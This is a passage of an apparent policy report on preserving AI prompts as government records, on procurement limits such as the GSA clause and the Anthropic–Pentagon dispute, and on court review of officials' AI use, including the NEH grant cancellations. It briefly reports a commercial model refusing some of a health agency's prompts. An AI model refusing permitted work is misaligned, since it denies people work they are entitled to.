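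The Army's rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a prompt was important. The duty to preserve prompts falls on whoever runs the system, so a soldier can't exempt a prompt by calling it a private note. The Archives' later guidance doesn't seem to prevent the Army's approach, because it lets agencies judge their own needs. It is unclear how well Army units have complied, and a later chief information officer could withdraw the memorandum.

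### Would the agency head's prompt survive?

On a plain reading of the guidance, the prompt in the benefits order is a federal record if the agency's system saved it, because the agency head typed it for an official purpose and the agency acted on it. The agency could hardly call it transitory, since 40,000 people might claim their money back and the prompt would be relevant to their claims.

The prompt could still disappear. If the platform doesn't save prompts, the agency might write a memo the next morning saying that it suspended the payments after a fraud review, without mentioning the travel records. If the platform does save them, an official could argue that the prompt is an intermediary record, because the agents used it to produce the list of names, and delete it once the list exists. This is a broad reading of the category, but the agency would be the first to judge whether it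 is too broad.

Her earlier conversations with the AI would be even easier to lose. Suppose she had first asked a chatbot whether any statute allows the match and how soon a court could stop it. The conversation is probably a record if she relied on the answers, but if she says she didn't, it looks like the abandoned research for the white paper. Yet the conversation might be the best evidence of whether she knew the order was unlawful.

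The guidance doesn't mention an agent's standing instructions, but they might count as code written for the agency. If an aide removed a line from those instructions telling the agents not to use tax records for other purposes, investigators would need both versions.

These questions would normally be settled by the agency's records officer and lawyers, who work for the agency head. The agents' changes to the payment accounts would probably be kept, since the agency needs them to pay people correctly, but those changes wouldn't show who gave the order. Under a rule like the Army's, the order and the afternoon's questions would be records from the start. Someone could still delete them, but would have no good argument for doing so.

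### Orders typed in the White House

Different rules apply if a White House aide gives the order. The Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after its fight with Richard Nixon over the Watergate tapes, makes presidential records the property of the United States, not the president. These records include electronic material that the president, the vice president or their staffs create or receive in their official duties, so a conversation with an AI system about a government decision should normally qualify. The Act excludes purely private material.

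The Presidential Records Act gives the president exclusive control of these records while he is in office. He may dispose of those without lasting value, but must first ask for the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist alerts Congress, the president must wait at least 60 days before destroying them. Congress can object during that time but cannot veto the disposal. When the president leaves office, the Archives takes custody of the records. The public can generally request them after five years, but a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve.

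The dispute over the Act began on 1 April 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that Congress had no authority to pass the Act and had used it to expand its own power at the president's expense. The office relied heavily on history, noting that presidents before Nixon treated their papers as their own and that Congress had to negotiate when it wanted some, as it did with George Washington in 1792. It also argued that Congress could not take the president's papers, just as it could not take those of Supreme Court justices. By custom, the executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

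The next day, White House Counsel David Warrington issued new guidance telling staff to preserve material related to their duties and not to delete emails permanently. But they needed to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or action, or held information not available elsewhere. He also encouraged staff to write up any such information in an email or memo. Judge Bates saw that almost no texts would be kept, because each write-up would make the original redundant. Agencies could lose AI prompts in much the same way if they treated the prompts as intermediary records.

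Warrington's guidance did not cover records that the president or vice president personally creates, or the disposal of records. A White House spokeswoman promised "a rigorous records retention program", The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* reported. But at a hearing on 13 May, the government's lawyers could not tell Bates that the president would notify the Archivist before disposing of any records.

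The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight had sued within days of the guidance, and two other groups sued later. On 20 May, Bates granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the plaintiffs while the case continues. He found that the Act was probably constitutional. Congress may declare future presidential records to be federal property and then regulate them, he wrote, and may also promote accountability in the executive branch. The Supreme Court had upheld an earlier law on Nixon's papers in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. Every president since 1978 had complied with the Act, including Trump in his first term, and the government offered no evidence that compliance had been a burden.

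The order took effect on 26 May. It binds the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). Including the DOGE Service matters for AI because OMB's inventory of government AI leaves out that service's work.

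Bates left the president out of the order, because courts generally may not direct how a president performs his official duties. He also left out the vice president, without deciding whether he had the power to include him. The order also excludes the National Archives and the Justice Department, because the plaintiffs had probably not shown that either had harmed them. Aides must still preserve what the president sends them. If he dictates an instruction and an aide types it into an AI system, the order covers the aide's record. If he types it into a chatbot on his own phone and tells nobody, the Act still covers the instruction but the order does not.

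On appeal, the government has argued only that the entire Act is invalid, according to the American Historical Association (2026), a plaintiff. At the appeals court hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer on what would limit a president's authority over his work documents (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). The panel appeared deeply doubtful of the government's case, according to a New York Times account relayed in Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled since. Michael Edney, a lawyer who served in the George W. Bush administration, told NPR he thinks the government wants the Supreme Court to decide the question (KJZZ, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*).

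Even if the Act survives, an official could have a reason to send a controversial order from the White House instead of an agency, because the public could not request the White House copy until years after the president left office. But if the aide's instruction went to the benefits agency's AI agents, the agency would hold its own copy, and the Federal Records Act would cover that copy as it would any other prompt.

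### Can the public request AI conversations?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask an agency for its records. According to National Law Review, no federal appeals court has directly decided whether those include chatbot conversations, but older cases suggest how one might rule. In *Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that material counts as an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. To judge control, courts ask whether the agency can use and dispose of the material, whether its staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files.

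*Cause of Action Institute v. OMB* (2021) looks like the worst precedent for treating instruction logs as agency records. An appeals court held that browsing histories saved automatically on government computers were not agency records, because the agencies didn't use them and employees largely decided whether to keep or delete them. An instruction log that nobody reads would also be saved automatically and unused, but employees couldn't delete it. If the agency sets the retention period and can retrieve any entry, it has much more control over the log than the agencies in that case had over browsing histories.

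In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), an appeals court ruled that FOIA can cover work emails even if they are in a private account. An official who uses a personal chatbot account for agency business may therefore be creating records that the public can request. Conversations that only the AI company holds are harder to obtain. Under *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), an agency generally doesn't have to obtain private material that it never acquired. An agency that left its logs with the vendor could rely on that case, unless its contract gave it control of them.

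People are already seeking records of government AI use. The legal group Democracy Forward sued in 2025 to obtain the queries, instructions and outputs of AI that agencies had allegedly used, but the case has produced no reported ruling on whether these are agency records. In January 2026, Pennsylvania's open records office let the governor's office withhold, as personal working papers, certain ChatGPT conversations that employees had not shared. It did not let the governor's office withhold all of the conversations that staff had shared or reviewed in an AI pilot. Federal courts needn't follow the decision because it rests on state law, but its distinction between shared and unshared conversations resembles the Archives' exception for personal convenience.

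The prompt in the benefits order would probably be an agency record under FOIA if the agency's own system held it. An agency may withhold discussions that precede a decision, and might use that exemption for the agency head's afternoon of legal questions. It would have more trouble withholding the order itself, because the order is the decision. But a journalist could obtain the prompt only by knowing enough to request it, and only if the agency had not already deleted it.

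### Should every AI log be a federal record?

Forethought's proposal to classify all logs of government AI use as federal records would remove most of these arguments. Nobody would have to predict which prompts might matter, and the agency head could not justify deleting a conversation by saying it was only for her own use.

Storage cost is a poor reason not to keep the logs, since even the generous estimate for several million users was about $372,000 a year for one copy. Reviewing the logs for release would cost far more. An office of 200 people who each sent 20 prompts on 250 working days would produce a million prompts a year. If someone requested them all, and staff spent half a minute on each to remove exempt material, the review would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for four people. Agencies could search for relevant entries first, but a few broad requests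 would still be a burden.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The logs would hold claimants' details, which would attract hackers, and whatever employees ask a chatbot about their own lives. FOIA exempts much personal information from release, but that doesn't stop a boss from reading what her staff have asked. An official could use a complete log to look for disloyal employees, so an agency head shouldn't be able to browse it alone.

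Officials may also seek less candid advice. The Justice Department makes this argument against the Presidential Records Act, and Bates found it weak, partly because the public has to wait years to see the records. Former senior national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court that the Act did not chill advice, and former Archives leaders described compliance as largely routine and handled by IT systems, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). But their experience is mostly with memos and emails, and people ask a chatbot things they would never put in a memo. Agency records also lack the five-year wait, so an agency official depends on the disclosure exemptions to keep her questions private. If she doesn't trust them, she may use her own phone, which would leave a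 worse record than the present rules do.

Most of these drawbacks depend on how long the logs last and who can read them, and a record doesn't have to be permanent or public. The Archives could approve a schedule that lets ordinary chats expire after 180 days but keeps for years any instructions that lead an agent to change someone's payments, legal status or official file. Both would be federal records, so nobody could lawfully delete them early. This would preserve most of the evidence in the benefits order without keeping most of the trivia.

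### What a statute would have to add

Congress would first have to require any AI agent that can take consequential actions to save each instruction before carrying it out, along with the standing instructions and permissions in force at the time. Without that requirement, the agency head could still use a system that saves nothing, even if Congress changed the definition of a record. The statute should also define the instructions as records from the moment an official gives them, whether or not anyone uses them again, and should not let a later memo replace the original.

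If a vendor runs the system, the law should require the contract to give the agency ownership of the logs and the right to retrieve them, which would deal with the problem in *Forsham*. The law should also require the logs to be tamper-evident, with some of the evidence of tampering kept outside the agency, because a duty to preserve means little if nobody can detect a breach.

Someone other than the agency head or the Attorney General would need to be able to enforce the law. Congress could require the software to notify the Archivist and the agency's inspector general whenever anyone deletes a log entry early or turns logging off. It could also let people sue to preserve the instructions behind an AI agent's decision to stop their benefits. These people would have a strong interest in the missing record, but they can't sue over the log if they don't know that an AI system was involved.

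A statute for agencies would not cover instructions that exist only in the White House. Edney believes Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law for presidents, and he objects mainly to the parts of the present Act that give Congress automatic access and presume eventual publication. His view suggests a narrower rule that would require the White House to keep presidential AI logs but leave access to be decided by a court or later negotiation. Congress couldn't use such a rule to see the benefits order the next morning, but the order would be preserved for anyone later entitled to request it.

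## Do limits written into AI purchases bind the officials who use the AI?

Most limits now written into AI purchases bind the company that sells the AI rather than the official who uses it, and the government can usually change them. Purchases are still a natural place to limit how officials use AI, because contractors help develop most of the AI that agencies deploy. Purchase terms can also apply before an official gives the AI an instruction, whereas records laws mostly help afterwards.

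### From a statute to a product setting

A rule can enter a federal purchase at several levels. Congress can pass a statute, or forbid agencies to spend money on a particular use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal buying, turns some statutes into standard contract clauses, and agencies add their own clauses. The contract itself may include the vendor's usage policy. Finally, whoever configures the product chooses settings that determine what the software will do.

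The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic shows how a rule travels down these levels. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a risky supplier. A standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, then forbids contractors to use excluded products in performing a contract, and contract modifications name Anthropic as excluded, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). A limit on officials could travel the same way, but at each level different people can remove it:

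| Level | Who can change or waive it | Who can go to court over it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress can change it. Officials can waive it only if it lets them | People it protects, if they have a right to sue |
| Spending condition | Congress, which usually has to renew it every year | Rarely anyone outside government |
| FAR clause | The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA write it jointly. An agency can authorize a deviation | Mainly bidders and contractors |
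| Agency clause | The agency | Mainly bidders and contractors |
| Contract | The agency and the vendor, by agreement | The agency and the vendor |
| Product settings | Whoever holds administrator rights | Nobody, unless a law or contract fixes the settings |

A vendor can claim breach of contract when a government customer breaks a usage limit, but only if it finds out and is willing to take on the government. Standard terms for commercial purchases also require the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. The people harmed by the misuse aren't parties to the contract and normally can't enforce it. Of all these levels, only the settings can stop an action without anyone going to court, and they are the easiest to change.

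### OMB's two purchasing memoranda

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, was issued on 3 April 2025, the same day as M-25-21, OMB's rules on using AI. It covers contracts from solicitations issued about six months after that date or later, but not national security systems. Agencies must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Their contracts should also guard against dependence on one vendor, provide for continued testing, and require the vendor to support OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. That last term gives an agency what it needs to follow the practices in M-25-21, but the agency's chief AI officer can still waive them.

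M-26-04, which OMB issued on 11 December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". It requires every new solicitation for a language model to include terms requiring the model to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break either principle. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, and do so before exercising any option to extend them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, though contracts signed by then would presumably keep their terms.

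The vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a contact for complaints. An agency may ask for more, including the standing instructions the vendor gives the model and the kinds of output its filters block. OMB wants agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that an agency can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

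These purchase terms don't limit what an official may ask the AI to do. The neutrality principle forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by" the user or readily accessible to him, so no one breaches it when an official asks a chatbot for a partisan speech. Agencies must collect the vendor's list of forbidden uses, but OMB doesn't tell officials to follow it. Truthful and neutral AI agents could still carry out the benefits order and suspend 40,000 payments.

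### GSA's clause

GSA has tried to write more detailed terms for the AI it buys for other agencies. Its first draft, released in March 2026, would have made vendors' limits nearly useless. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though the vendor would not have had to retrain its model. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. The draft required "eyes off" handling, which let the vendor's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary, so a vendor would have had little chance of noticing misuse.

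In June GSA withdrew both the broad license and the rule against refusals. The new draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the same changes. The new draft is better for anyone who wants purchases to limit use, because an order for document summaries would no longer license using the AI to suspend benefits. But the agency writes the scope of work, and an official who wants to do more can have it written broadly.

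GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The final clause does not seem to bring back the "any lawful Government purpose" license or the ban on refusals. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulation for a whole category of contracts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or goes through formal rulemaking with public comment.

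The part of GSA's AI contract clause most useful for dividing control requires the model to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system that reasons in steps or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an administrative audit trail. An agency could use these tools to make its AI agents wait for a second approver, but the clause doesn't require it to. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the clause governs the delivery of AI models, not their use.

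The final clause may even make instructions harder to preserve. The March draft counted logs as government data, which the government would own, but the final clause leaves metadata and logs out of its definition of data outputs. The vendor must also delete government data, which includes prompts, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. If the agency never exported the agency head's prompt in the benefits order, this deletion could erase the last copy, and the contracting officer who could prevent it works for her or for GSA.

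### Anthropic's limits at the Pentagon

Anthropic had usage limits in place at the Pentagon for more than a year. The policy that the department's suppliers accepted "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the department used its Claude models. Software on the government version scored prompts for risk but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

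If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or a business partner. In a smaller case, an Anthropic executive asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use, but the Pentagon later cited the executive's question as a sign of hostility.

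In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required every departmental contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term. In a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The designation came with a presidential order that all agencies stop using the company's products and an order from Hegseth that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

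Two courts have ruled on these actions and reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the company wasn't a supply chain risk under the statute before her, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor, and she didn't require it to accept Anthropic's limits. Her ruling protects a company from retaliation for insisting on a limit, but that limit no longer applies once the agency changes suppliers.

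On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that anyone, not only an "adversary", may sabotage a product, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. It held that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute meant hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful limits that officials dislike.

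On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

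Judge Lin emphasized the usage policy, which couldn't physically stop anybody, while the appeals court emphasized the refusals that Anthropic trains into the model, which can stop an official. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. If the appeals court's reading survives, the vendor limits that work best will also carry the greatest legal risk. A refusal that Congress required or the agency itself ordered would presumably be safer, because the vendor would no longer be overriding its customer.

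Critics of vendor limits have a fair argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time whenever it wanted an exception. Anthropic offered this as a way to loosen its limits, but it would have made a private company the second approver for a military operation, and nobody could have overruled it. The evidence before Lin does weaken the fear of a sudden shutdown, because Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The government eventually argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version.

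### Limits that Congress has enacted or considered

An "any lawful use" term permits whatever the law doesn't forbid, so its effect depends on how much Congress has forbidden. Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Surveillance statutes apply whether or not an agency uses AI. But agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to get, and AI makes it much easier to combine that data into a profile of each person. Forethought wants Congress to close this gap.

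Congress stated in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it set no penalty for violating that policy. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in 2023 that did not become law, would have gone further and barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The spending ban would have given officials a reason to refuse an order and auditors something to check, while the policy statement mainly expresses to the Pentagon what Congress hopes for.

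For other autonomous weapons, defense authorization acts mostly require reports. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither act stops the department from rescinding the directive. According to Forethought, no rule specifically covers general-purpose AI in the military, although such systems could one day command whole battalions. Forethought also suggests software that stops autonomous weapons from working in certain places.

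For approvals, the closest enacted rule is still the 1988 law on computer matching, which applies to the match itself, whatever software runs it. No equivalent rule covers instructions to AI agents. The proposals from Forethought to require logs and to flag suspicious AI behavior to Congress have not been enacted. Forethought sees an opportunity in the annual defense and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass them and adding a provision is easier than passing a separate law. The new Democratic majorities may be more willing to use these bills from January, but the president could veto them.

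### A clause for the benefits order

A rule aimed at the benefits order might read:

> No agency may use an AI system to stop payments, or to choose whose payments to stop, if this affects more than 1,000 people in 30 days, unless an officer of another agency first approves the exact list and its legal basis. This rule applies to any system the agency buys, builds or borrows, and to any action that in effect withholds a payment. In an emergency, an agency may hold payments for up to 24 hours without this approval. No official may otherwise waive this rule. Anyone who loses a payment because of a violation may sue for the money and for resulting losses.

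If the rule were an ordinary contract term, the agency head could tell her contracting officer to ask the vendor to delete it that evening, and a vendor hoping for a renewal would have little reason to refuse. An agency clause would be only slightly harder to remove. GSA used a class deviation to introduce its AI clause without a formal rulemaking, and it could remove the clause just as quickly. If the rule were in a statute, nobody in the agency could amend it. The threshold would need adjusting for large programs, where more than 1,000 suspensions a month may be routine.

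The agency head's lawyers would then look for a loophole in the wording. If the rule covered only AI systems that "stop" payments, she could have the agents write the list and let ordinary payment software stop the payments. The draft therefore covers choosing people as well as stopping their money. Marking accounts "under review" wouldn't get around the rule either, because the effect is the same. She could still claim that staff had chosen the 40,000 people and the AI had only formatted the list. Her lawyers would be the first to judge that claim, unless the payment system blocked large batches that lacked a recorded approval.

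Purchasing rules also don't cover AI that agencies get without buying it. OMB doesn't apply M-26-04's requirements to models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licenses, though it wants agencies to check those models first. It lets each agency decide whether the requirements should cover models the agency builds itself. An agency head could have her staff download an open-source model and run it on the agency's own computers, without a vendor or contract. A rule that covers the benefits order therefore has to govern how officials use AI, and Congress can put it in the same statute as its purchasing rules.

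To sue in federal court, people need standing, which means the conduct they challenge caused them a concrete harm that a court can remedy. The 40,000 claimants would have such a harm, since they lost money, but they could not enforce a contract term because the promise would belong to the vendor, which lost nothing. The draft solves this by giving claimants a right to sue. A Lawfare article by legal scholars leaves open whether Congress should create a general right to damages when government AI violates citizens' rights. A narrow right tied to missing payments is easier to defend because the harm is easy to prove and price. It would work less well for surveillance, since people seldom learn that they were targets.

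Even this version would not stop the order if the agents' account could still change every payment. The order would go through overnight, and 40,000 people would then have strong grounds to sue. To prevent this, Congress would have to require agencies to build the approval into the payment system's permissions and to log any change to those permissions.

### Slower purchases and lost suppliers

Even sensible contract terms take time to write and can burden suppliers. GSA took about seven months to get from its first draft to a clause in force, and it dropped much of the draft. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for the large AI developer whose model it used, even though it had accepted that developer's terms by clicking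 a button. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, suggested excluding AI that is embedded in everyday software or that helps staff without producing what the government is buying.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the June version, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA responded by exempting back-office uses, capping what a contractor owes for shutting down a failed system at 25% of the order, and passing duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Without these changes, small companies might well have left the market.

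These complaints were mostly about duties on sellers. A limit on what officials may do with the AI would burden sellers much less, since the agency has to obey it. Sellers would need products that can pause for an approval and keep a record, which GSA's clause already comes close to requiring. Agencies would bear the larger burden, because their lawful mass suspensions would have to wait for someone else's approval.

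The Pentagon lost a supplier without Congress imposing any limit. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, although Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities". At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. As long as that is true, a company that insists on a limit loses the business to one that doesn't, and the official who wanted the limit removed still gets an AI system. A statutory limit would bind the department whichever company it chose.

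## Can courts see and review what government AI did?

A law limiting government AI protects people only if a judge can find out that an official broke it. People who challenge a federal agency in court mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are unlawful, arbitrary or capricious. The judge normally works from documents that the agency collects. If the agency leaves out what its officials asked an AI system, the judge may never learn that they used one.

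### What a judge reviews

People can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act only over a final decision, one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. A chatbot's draft memo doesn't count, but a suspended payment almost certainly does. Plaintiffs must also show that the decision harmed them. They sue the agency or its officials, not the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that he isn't an "agency" under the Act. Claimants in some programs, including Social Security, normally have to go through the agency's own appeals first.

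The judge then reviews the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided. The leading case is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), in which residents and conservation groups challenged a highway through a Memphis park. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the road without written findings, and the government defended the approval with statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected those statements as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for review on the full record. It said a judge could question the officials if the record didn't explain the decision.

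An agency must also examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. In *State Farm* (1983), the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would work. The Court held the decision arbitrary because the government never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

An agency must also give its real reason for a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court called his reason contrived and sent the decision back to his department. A judge could likewise catch an agency head who suspended payments for one reason and announced another, but only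 with evidence like those emails.

### Do prompts belong in the record?

Courts define the whole record as "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". An AI system's answer easily fits that definition if an official relies on it. So does the prompt, because nobody can evaluate an answer without knowing the question. The case for including standing instructions and model settings is weaker, since an official may never have seen them, but "indirectly" should cover instructions that shaped the answer. No federal appeals court seems to have decided any of these questions.

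An AI agent may read thousands of files that no official opens, which makes it harder to decide what belongs in the record. An agency could argue that its decisionmaker considered only the agent's final list. Judges have good reason to reject that argument, because it would let an official shrink the record by delegating more work to the agent.

The agency also cannot recreate a missing output by running the prompt again, since the same prompt can produce a different answer and the vendor may have replaced the model. If the agency asks the model to explain the output, it will get a plausible account, but one written after the decision, much like the statements the Court rejected in *Overton Park*.

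### The humanities grants

The fullest public account of officials making a decision with a chatbot comes from two lawsuits over humanities grants. In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and public history, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon 2026), describes how two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose which grants to cancel.

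President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH's staff had rated its grants for links to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff considered unrelated. He asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the chatbot to answer yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, and yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Fox copied the answers into the lists that DOGE used to cancel grants.

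NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know about the use of ChatGPT. On 1 April he urged DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally moved fast to avoid government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations". Advocates of dividing control want employees to keep that ability to slow decisions.

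The government's first version of the record contained none of this. Its 27 documents, all from NEH, didn't show who had selected the grants, by what criteria or with what tools. In December 2025, McMahon found that the government had not reviewed the files in good faith. Her order in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2025) required the government to search every executive agency that had played any role, including messages on any app, and required four officials to testify. About 3,700 more documents arrived in January 2026, more than eight months after the first lawsuit. They also showed violations of the Federal Records Act, according to *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page by the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs.

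The new documents changed McMahon's ruling on whether DOGE had acted without legal authority. In July 2025, she had provisionally blocked the cancellations because they probably punished grant holders for their viewpoints, but she found that the plaintiffs hadn't yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. After seeing the emails and testimony, she ruled that DOGE had made the decisions and had no authority to make them. She also found violations of free speech and equal protection.

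The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon called the chatbot "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), and held that using it did not excuse the government. If other courts agree, officials won't be able to blame software for what they asked it to do.

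This is one trial judge's ruling, based on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority, not on the APA's test of reasoned decision-making. The plaintiffs could demand emails and testimony partly because they had a free-speech claim. According to a court filing quoted by Law & Crime, McMahon had ordered months earlier that the case would not be limited to an administrative record. Someone with only an ordinary APA claim usually can't demand such evidence unless she first shows that the record is incomplete.

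### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

The APA doesn't cover state and local agencies, so people who challenge their formulas often rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which also binds federal agencies. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after its Medicaid program used a spreadsheet formula to cut their support budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the court ordered its release, which let the plaintiffs' experts examine how the state had built it. The state had discarded most of the past records it collected because they were incomplete or not believable, and had fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and that the state's notices didn't give them a fair chance to object.

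Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results but kept its software secret, even from the district, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial but dismissed some of their other claims. He wouldn't make SAS reveal its trade secrets, but he reasoned that if a policy based on a secret formula can't provide minimum due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they couldn't independently verify.

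Both judges refused to let secrecy defeat the claim. But these formulas gave the same output for the same input, so an expert could test them long afterwards. A one-off instruction to an AI agent can be tested later only if somebody saved it.

### Privileges that keep evidence from a judge

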